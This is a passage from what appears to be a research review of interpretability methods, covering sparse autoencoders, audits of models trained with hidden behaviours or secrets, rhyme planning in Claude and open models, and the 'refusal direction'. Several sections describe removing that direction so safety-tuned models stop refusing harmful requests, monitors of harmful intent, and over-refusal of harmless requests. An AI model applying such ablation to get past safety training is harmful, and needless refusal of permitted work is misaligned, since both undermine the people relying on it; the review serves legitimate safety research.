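Other studies found similar results for SAEs, but not for every tool that uses activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to keep secrets, such as the user's gender. SAEs consistently helped another model guess the secrets, but less than the best methods that used only inputs and outputs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested language models trained to answer questions about activations. These models were better at uncovering the secrets than earlier tools that examine a model's internals, and they matched or beat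 the best input-output methods on two of the three tasks. Activations can evidently provide useful hints, but an SAE may not be the best way to get them.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training, so these success rates may not carry over to real audits. Still, anyone who defends SAEs as tools for discovery needs to show that they suggest better hypotheses than methods that take fewer resources do, not just that later tests can catch their mistakes.

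### When discovery affects justification

Discovery and justification are harder to separate in practice, because a tool can influence which hypotheses researchers test. In AuditBench, some agents received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. They questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the chat-only agents, but they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Petri is not an interpretability tool, but a list of latents could narrow an investigation in the same way.

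Researchers narrow the list further. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after training on narrow examples of bad advice. From 2.1 million latents, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, then the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers when used for steering, including one they called the "toxic persona" latent. A related study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), chose latents by hand and prioritized those whose descriptions involved themes such as jailbreaks, toxicity and deception. A latent with an innocent-sounding description was less likely to be chosen, even if it mattered more.

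This kind of selection also makes some results less impressive. It is no surprise that the ten latents can steer GPT-4o towards misalignment, since the researchers chose them for that reason. Researchers also select which examples to publish, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their attribution graphs. Cywiński and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the examples in one figure for clarity. Someone who read only about the AI regulation case in AuditBench would get a much better impression of SAEs than the full results support.

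A more subtle problem arises when researchers use the same latent to form a hypothesis and to test it. Suppose a latent labelled "unfamiliar name" has the direction 0.8u + 0.6v, where u represents unfamiliarity and v represents an apologetic tone, and only v makes the model decline to answer. Adding ten times this direction adds 8 along u and 6 along v. The model declines more often, which seems to confirm that unfamiliarity causes refusals, although u had no effect. Random control directions would not reveal the mistake, because they contain almost none of v. Researchers would need to steer with u and v separately, or find a direction for unfamiliarity from labelled examples that all have the same tone.

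Such a test is only partly circular. The SAE does not determine how the original model responds, so a change in the output is evidence that the direction matters, although the direction's label remains in doubt.

Using an SAE to check an edit can also mislead, because the model's later layers use the activation itself rather than the encoder's output. Che and Li edited the singular and plural latents in two ways. One added the latents' decoder directions, while the other adjusted the activation until the SAE's encoder output almost exactly the intended strengths. The adjusted edit was far more accurate as measured by the SAE, but it reproduced only 80% of the natural difference in the model's verb preference, compared with 95% for the simpler edit.

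Evidence from outside the SAE is more convincing. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad advice, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had a "bad boy" or similar persona. This supports the persona hypothesis without relying on any latent, although it comes from different models.

Che and Li tested the known-entity latent with a change in ordinary inputs. Gemma's accuracy on questions about an entity was 11.2 percentage points higher when the questions used its common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so that activation carried nearly all of the benefit. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

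## Planning in rhyming verse, from the first finding to later tests

Gemma's entity latents looked important under strong steering but did badly in stricter tests. A more widely known finding, made with a similar tool, has held up better. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks candidate rhyme words before it writes the line that will end with one of them. Three teams and one researcher working alone have since looked for the same behaviour in open models, partly with methods that don't need a sparse dictionary. Their results show which parts of the claim hold in other models and which may be specific to Claude.

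### "Grab it" and "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, writing something sensible and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. It could also have planned the line by choosing "rabbit" first and writing the rest to fit.

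Researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to trace an attribution graph backwards from "rabbit". An important part of the graph was at the line-break token at the end of the first line. Latents on "it" activated latents for the rhyming sound, which activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" latents then promoted that word at the end of the second line.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents in Claude and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They repeated this intervention at one token after another, and the prediction for the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "green" latent is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, and has no special connection with poetry.

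The researchers also looked at the words before the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" latents promoted latents for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, Claude wrote a line that led up to the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Finally, they added "rabbit" or "green" latents in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude's line normally ended in "the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

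The 70% measures how often Claude wrote towards a word that the researchers had planted. The evidence on how often it picks a word by itself is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack latents for some of the words Claude plans. They present their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is.

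### Forward and backward planning in open models

Later researchers needed a stricter definition of planning, and *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. In forward planning, the model creates a representation at an early position, encoding properties of a later goal word. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

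Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make both parts explicitly causal. First, the representation of a goal word must cause the model to produce that word later, after at least one other token. Second, the representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the goal word. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from saying "Austin" later, this is forward planning. It is also backward planning only if the representation helps to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

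Predicting a later word from an activation is not enough for either part. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting requires no plan.

In rhyme, backward planning distinguishes planning from improvisation. Forward planning is less surprising, because any model that rhymes has to carry information about the first line's sound to the end of the second.

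Maar and colleagues looked for both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as words ending in "-ight", with 85 first lines for each group. To steer from one rhyme to another, they added the difference-in-means direction, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token near the end of the first line. They then sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines.

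The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering, except for the models that were already worst at rhyming. This result alone does not rule out improvisation. If steering makes "bird" resemble a word ending in "-ight", a model that uses the first line only when it needs a rhyme will also end its line in "-ight".

The words before the rhyme provide better evidence. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the same model fill in the missing word. If the model had written the second line towards a rhyme, it should still tend to choose a word with that rhyme. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and they recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as reliably as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines. For example, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma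 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Even someone who had not seen the first line might guess "light" after "bathed in a golden".

The steering direction could include some meaning as well as sound, because many lines that end in "-ight" may be about night or light. A change of subject could then explain part of the effect. Still, the result is good evidence for some backward planning, even in models with a billion parameters.

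Hanna and Ameisen studied planning over a shorter span of text in five Qwen-3 models. They gave the models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

Transcoder latents for the coming noun were active before the article. Setting these latents to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying randomly chosen latents did not help.

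One objection is that the "accountant" latent might promote "an" directly, with no reasoning from noun to article. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test with all other latents frozen, the effect was much weaker, so most of it passes through other latents, including some that promote articles. Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found similar latents and the smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog".

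Maar and colleagues say planning starts at a billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen say it emerges with scale. These claims are compatible because the researchers measure different things. Maar and colleagues count any reliable shift towards the goal as planning, and they also found weaker planning in smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the model gets the article right, and they found early signs of the same mechanism in models that usually get it wrong.

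### How far ahead the plan reaches

The two teams seem to disagree about couplets. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and their largest model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. When they traced the process, they found little sign of a plan as the larger models began the second line. Towards the end of that line, latents for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound, which is closer to improvisation than to the planning reported in Claude.

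To test for planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme latents at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is good evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme while it filled the gap. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often in those lines, but it did so about equally often in both sets.

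Maar and colleagues found backward planning in Qwen models too, but their test is more sensitive to small effects than Hanna and Ameisen's. It removes the first line, so the unfinished second line is the only clue to the rhyme and even a faint hint can be detected. Hanna and Ameisen left a very strong rhyme signal in place, which could mask such a hint. Their rule for finding rhyme latents also missed many of them. Together, the results suggest that Qwen's lines lean slightly towards the rhyme but that the model does not prepare for it far in advance.

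Maar and colleagues' own analysis of Gemma 2 9B also suggests that planning affects only a short stretch of words before the rhyme. Two attention heads carry most of the rhyme information into the second line. In four couplets, copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced 59–93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they influence the choice of next word mostly near the end of the second line. Even in the rabbit couplet, "like" comes only three words before the rhyme, although some of Claude's steered lines differ from the originals starting with the first word.

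Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning for specific words. In a small minority of couplets, a latent for a word such as "night" was active early enough to produce a set phrase like "in the night". They also steered models by adding latents of this kind while the models continued children's stories. When a continuation was coherent and contained the word, larger models were more likely to have written a phrase that led up to it. The effect depended heavily on steering strength.

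Most open models seem to plan a rhyme sound rather than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models towards either "night" or "light". Because the two words rhyme, steering could favour one over the other only if the model planned the word itself. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. It worked less well than steering towards a rhyme, though better in the larger model. Claude's planning may differ from theirs only in degree.

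### The last word or the line break

The claim that planning happens at the line break has the least support from tests on models other than Claude. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026) studied why in *Where's the Plan?*. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme word from a single activation. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, so all three models have information about the rhyme at the line break. But this information may be there merely because the line break attends to the last word of the first line, and later tokens may never use it.

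To find out, they used activation patching. For example, they copied the activation at one position from a first line ending in "fear" into a run where the same line ended in "fright". A successful patch produced second lines such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they copied the activations at every layer. Each figure comes from 100 completions.

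| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui copied one layer at a time in that model, the effect of the last word fell sharply around layer 30, while the effect of the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move the information from the last word to the line break. Sending the other rhyme through these heads alone redirected 57% of the completions.

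The 63% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. But Ma and Rui also steered with average differences on a much larger set and found the same transfer at about the same layer.

Even this model can rhyme without the information at the line break, although that information can redirect the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break, the model still rhymed and planned well. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word.

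Lindsey and colleagues' result for Claude is also narrower than it first appears, because their position test used latents for particular words, which are active only at the line break. They did not test whether Claude also uses the rhyming sound at the last word, though their own graph starts from latents at that word.

### A replication and its correction

In April 2026, a replication on open models seemed to confirm that planning happens at a single position. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin used open cross-layer transcoders on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for an early commitment that later layers do not correct. One prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final rhyme, ending "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed latents for words that rhyme with "about"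 and added one for "around".

Making the edit at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%. Making it at any other token had almost no effect. In 70% of 136 combinations of prompts and rhymes in Gemma, the added word was most likely when the edit was at the last token. This figure matches Claude's success rate only by coincidence, since the two measure different things.

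The last token of the prompt comes right before the rhyme, so at that point the model has nothing left to plan. In a corrected version from July 2026, Jacopin acknowledges that this position differs from Claude's and reports that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models. Jacopin also withdraws some readings of which latents were active, because the software had read activations from the wrong point in each layer.

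Jacopin gives the details in a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026). Three rhyme latents had seemed active at the last token, one with a strength of 0.98, but the true strength of all three was exactly zero. Jacopin determined which reading was right by testing how well the transcoder rebuilt the model's outputs from each point in the layer. The steering results did not depend on the faulty readings.

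The follow-up also tests the line break more fairly by ending the prompt there, so the model has to write the whole last line. Adding the "around" latent at the line break made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original rhyme. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but the increase disappeared once Jacopin excluded lines that contained the added word before the end.

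This experiment and the one on Claude used different kinds of latents. Jacopin chose latents whose directions directly promote a word, while Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a completed rhyme. Jacopin's latents affected whichever word came next, whereas the "green" latent in Claude had no effect just before the rhyme and a large effect at the line break. A failure with one kind of latent is therefore weak evidence about the other.

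Jacopin's final test avoids this problem because it doesn't use a transcoder. It uses pairs of poems that are identical up to the last word of the third line. Copying the entire activation at the line break from one poem to the other, at every layer, gave the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. The difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. Jacopin could run the test only on Gemma 2 2B because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely. However, Ma and Rui's results for other small models agree with the Gemma result.

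Jacopin thinks these findings limit where Claude's result applies but do not refute it, because Claude is far larger than the models tested. However, size cannot be the whole explanation. The line break matters in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and nobody has explained why.

### Which parts of the claim survived

The original report combined several claims, and the later tests support them to different degrees.

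| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Good evidence in individual poems, both for the rhyme and for the words before it | Good evidence for rhyme; weaker evidence for the words before it |
| Location | Latents for planned words act at the line break | The last word in every model that Maar and colleagues steered; also the line break in two Gemma models |
| Reach | Planted words can reshape a whole line | Usually a few words near the end |
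| Generality | Planned words visible in about half of the poems | Varies with the model and the task |

The finding that language models can plan rhymes has held up best, because researchers have found planning with different tools in different models. Planning at the line break has held up only for some models, so it is still reasonable to claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme word there, but false to claim that language models do so in general.

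There is also little evidence for a general planning mechanism. Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan separately for each common task. Their experiments on Spanish articles mostly failed because Qwen-3 had few latents for the upcoming noun.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment on Claude. Hanna and Ameisen's study isn't fully independent, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and took part in the original experiment. The other three sets of experiments come from outside the company, but they test whether the finding extends to other models, not whether it was right about Claude.

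### What the case means for premise 3

The rabbit graph led to specific predictions, and interventions on Claude confirmed them. Other researchers then found related behaviour with average differences and activation patching, neither of which has any reconstruction error. The conclusion that Claude planned this rhyme was therefore justified in March 2025, before anyone had a better dictionary. This is a counterexample to premise 3, which implies that researchers should have drawn no conclusion from the graph.

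The finding has the weaknesses we would expect if the dictionary were faulty. In the poems where no planning latents were visible, nobody can tell whether Claude improvised. Similarly, Jacopin's search of the open transcoders found no more rhyme latents at the line break than at other tokens, but this was poor evidence that the models had no plan there. Patching made the case much stronger.

Simpler tools could also have misled researchers. If Ma and Rui had stopped after training their probes, they might have reported planning at the line break in three model families, even though only one of the models used the information the probes found. A perfect reconstruction of the activation would not have prevented this mistake.

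Planning in rhyme is unusually easy to check. Researchers know roughly where the rhyming word will come and which words would fit, and they can score thousands of lines automatically with a pronouncing dictionary. They have none of these advantages when they look for a hidden objective. Researchers also tested the poem study so often because its result was striking, so its success can't be used to estimate how many other claims from attribution graphs would hold up if tested.

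It is unclear from this case whether the discovery required the transcoder. Maar and colleagues' method needs only a set of first lines and some averages, so someone could have used it to find planning first, but they took the idea from the study of Claude.

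## The refusal direction

Another finding that counts against waiting came from a much simpler tool than a transcoder. Chat models learn during post-training to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one difference-in-means direction controls this behaviour in each of 13 open models. Later researchers confirmed that such directions affect refusal, but they also found other directions that do so and kinds of refusal that the original direction barely affects.

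### Necessity and sufficiency

Arditi and colleagues studied models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At many points in each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They then chose one of these directions for each model based on performance on separate validation prompts.

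They then ran two tests on new instructions, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, they removed the component along it from the models' activations and checked whether the models stopped refusing harmful requests. To test whether it is sufficient, they added the direction and checked whether the models refused harmless requests. Both interventions changed whether the models refused.

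A direction can pass a test of necessity but fail a test of sufficiency, or the reverse. For example, a direction that carries only part of what refusal requires could be necessary but not sufficient.

Two other details of the experiments strengthen the causal claim. Removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics, so it did not simply break the models. In the sufficiency test, the added vector was only as long as the gap between the two averages, whereas the first claim about Gemma's entity latents relied on very strong steering.

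But passing both tests does not show that a direction is the only one that controls refusal. Suppose a model first represents a request as harmful along one direction, and a later layer uses this to trigger refusal along another. Removing either direction would prevent refusal and adding either would cause it, so both would pass.

The method also returns a single direction at each point in the model, whatever the underlying structure. If half of the harmful prompts shift the activation by (2, 0) and the other half by (0, 2), the average shift is (1, 1), which matches the direction of neither. Removing that direction from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which has half the original squared length. The tests can show that this remainder is too weak to make the model refuse, but not that it is absent.

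Arditi and colleagues were more cautious in their discussion than in their title. They called the result an existence proof and said their method of extracting the direction was probably not optimal. They also acknowledged that the direction's meaning was unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. One steered model refused a question about the health benefits of yoga, with a response stating that yoga could be dangerous.

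### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for directions that pass similar tests, instead of computing one from averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the directions b are at right angles to one another. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions had weak effects as the number of dimensions grew.

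Part of this result could occur even if later layers respond to only one direction, w. Five directions at right angles to one another can each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w. Adding any of them, or any mixture with positive weights, would increase the component along w and could cause refusal. But removing one of the five from an activation that points along w would reduce that component by only a fifth. The removal test is therefore better evidence of several dimensions, and Wollschläger and colleagues used it to measure their cones.

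Directions at right angles can still affect each other. The researchers found that removing one refusal direction also shrank the activation's component along another in later layers. They defined two directions as representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activation unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, their effects partly added up, as one would expect if they belonged to different mechanisms.

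It is less clear how much the model uses these directions on ordinary requests. Optimization could select any direction that changes the output, including one that ordinary text never activates. Wollschläger and colleagues checked that text alone could change the component along one of their independent directions. However, they also produced that text by optimization, so the check shows only that some inputs can change the component, not that ordinary requests do.

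Their method also showed that the original direction affected more than refusal. Removing this difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Removing the optimized directions caused a drop that was 40% smaller on average across seven models.

All of this work was about harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of request in three models. The categories included requests that were too vague to answer, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles.

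Even so, adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had no clear effect in Qwen. Refusal rates can't differ much between directions when a model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added the directions at lower strengths. The directions did change the wording of the replies. For example, the direction for requests that treated the model as a person produced replies stressing that it was not human.

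A shared component could explain why different directions have such similar effects. If two directions each consist of the same shared part and a separate part at right angles to everything else, a cosine similarity of 0.5 between them means each has a similarity of about 0.71 with the shared part. Joad and colleagues found support for this explanation using sparse autoencoders, which showed a core of latents active across categories and many others specific to a few. But the shared part is not the whole mechanism, because after they removed the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety.

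Refusals that come from not knowing an answer also seem to differ from safety refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a direction specific to one type changed the reason a model gave. The knowledge direction made the model mention missing information more, and the safety direction made it mention harm more.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions are needed to control refusal before adding more brings little improvement. For safety refusals in two small models, one dimension was enough, and several different directions worked about equally well. This is compatible with the cones, because one direction can be enough even when others exist.

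When models had been told to refuse every request, removing even five dimensions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. However, the researchers derived these dimensions from completed replies and the safety directions from prompts, so the method may explain some of the difference. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise found that activations vary along more dimensions when models mistakenly refuse harmless requests than when they refuse harmful ones, but its measure includes all differences between the prompts, not only those related to refusal.

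The simplicity of safety refusals may partly reflect how developers trained the models. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction of a one-billion-parameter model to training examples whose refusals began in much the same way. More varied openings could spread the changes from training over more dimensions. If this holds for larger models, the single direction is a real property of the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, but future models need not have it.

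### Harmfulness and refusal

The original prompts could not show whether the direction represented harm or refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. A difference between the averages could therefore reflect either property or both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added the two missing cases, harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the fixed text after the request grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

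Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the sufficiency test could not be used to distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The table shows the pattern with two examples from their slides.

| Request | Usual answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
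|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

In the second row, adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

A commenter on the researchers' post pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the refusal direction might only promote words that often appear in refusals. The researchers agreed that its effect might be this shallow, and said that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what it does. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two directions differ than that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

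Harmfulness and refusal still tend to go together in ordinary use. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured both and found that the refusal reading tracked the harm reading. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results, since a model that refuses a request because it is harmful should show both. The paper also obtained its refusal reading by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, which again mixes the two properties. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, so it might be useful for detecting such requests. *HARC* (2026) ties the two directions together during training to make refusal more robust.

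Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied what information refusal depends on by swapping parts of the activations of OLMo-3, an open model, between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of moral directions, while the model's moral judgements depended on more of the set. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the set.

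In a similar but less thorough comparison, refusal in Llama 3.1 did depend on broader moral content. The internal causes of refusal may therefore differ between models, even if one direction is enough to change whether each model refuses.

### Other languages and reasoning models

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. A direction computed from English prompts affected refusal in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also transferred, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Yoruba was the weakest case, because the models often failed to refuse in Yoruba to begin with.

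In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the study on one Qwen model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction transferred well to most of the languages tested. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

This does not show that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Tajik. The model seldom refused harmful requests in Bashkir or Tajik, and its activations for harmful and harmless prompts were barely separated, so the difference between their averages is probably a poor measure of refusal. Adding the English direction still more than halved the share of harmful requests that the model answered in each language.

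The claim needed more revision for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four such models 1,946 prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Refusal varied much less among answers that shared a chain of thought than among all of a model's answers to the same prompt. So whether a model would refuse was not always determined before the reasoning began.

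Difference-in-means directions still affected refusal in all four models, but less reliably than in earlier chat models. Removing them also typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5–30%, so some of the effect on refusal may have come from general damage to the models.

### Whether waiting would have helped

The causal claim was robust. Researchers have changed whether models refuse harmful requests by intervening on a difference-in-means direction, in several model families and many languages. "A single direction" was a simplification. It is adequate for predicting that one intervention will affect most safety refusals in an ordinary chat model, but wrong as an account of everything a model represents about harm and refusal, or of why it declines other requests.

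Most of the corrections did not need a better tool. Zhao and colleagues still used differences between averages, but separated harmfulness from refusal by choosing different prompts and token positions. Joad and colleagues considered more kinds of refusal, and Ivanova considered more languages. Researchers could have done much of this in 2024. The reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested did not exist then, so even careful researchers could not have discovered how those models refuse.

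Wollschläger and colleagues needed a new method to search for cones, but they used the difference-in-means direction both to produce the example replies for their optimization and as a comparison for their results. Without the 2024 finding, they would have needed another source of examples and would have had no single-direction claim to test.

Arditi and colleagues could still have improved the claim in their title by writing "a direction" instead of "a single direction", which would have matched their evidence and stated limits. The difference mattered because, as Zhao and colleagues note, people often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness. More cautious wording and a few hundred differently chosen prompts would have done more to prevent that mistake than waiting for better tools.

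This case counts against only the broad form of premise 3, which covers every current tool. Unlike a sparse dictionary, a difference in means leaves no reconstruction error, so its success is not evidence that sparse dictionaries can support similar claims.

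## Sparse dictionaries compared with supervised methods

Researchers found the refusal direction with a supervised method, which starts from examples they have already sorted into groups. Linear probes and differences in means are both supervised, whereas researchers train sparse dictionaries without labels. If the field's most robust findings all came from supervised methods, researchers could drop sparse dictionaries, and premises 1 and 2 would matter much less.

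### Four meanings of "robust"

A finding can be robust because other researchers have replicated it, because it survives causal tests, or because it holds in many models. The findings on refusal and on planning in rhyme have both replicated well, although the refusal work began with averages and the rhyme work with a transcoder. The refusal finding holds in more models. Che and Li's dictionary latents for singular and plural subjects did best on strict causal tests, passing both the installation and removal tests, while the difference-in-means direction in Llama passed only one. So simple methods produced only some of the robust findings.

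People also call a method robust when it beats a simple baseline, but this describes the tool rather than the finding. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate questions, since a latent can be useful for controlling a model even if the account of its mechanism is wrong. An account can also be right even if the method that produced it has no advantage over a baseline. For example, Claude's plan to write "rabbit" would be just as real if a simpler method could have found it.

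Comparisons with baselines still matter because they help researchers decide which tools are worth their time. If a dictionary does badly at finding a concept that a probe finds easily, that is also some evidence that the dictionary's latents don't match the concepts people care about.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B can use all 3,584 entries of an activation, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE latents should be less prone to this and so work better on unfamiliar data.

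The task was to detect whether a user's prompt asked for something harmful. The researchers took harmful and harmless requests from two public collections and added jailbreaks, text meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. For the unfamiliar data, they used different collections, jailbreaks and ways of making prompts harmless.

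They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No probe on a single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

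Part of the problem was reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of latents. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts, it ranked one in 20 pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss.

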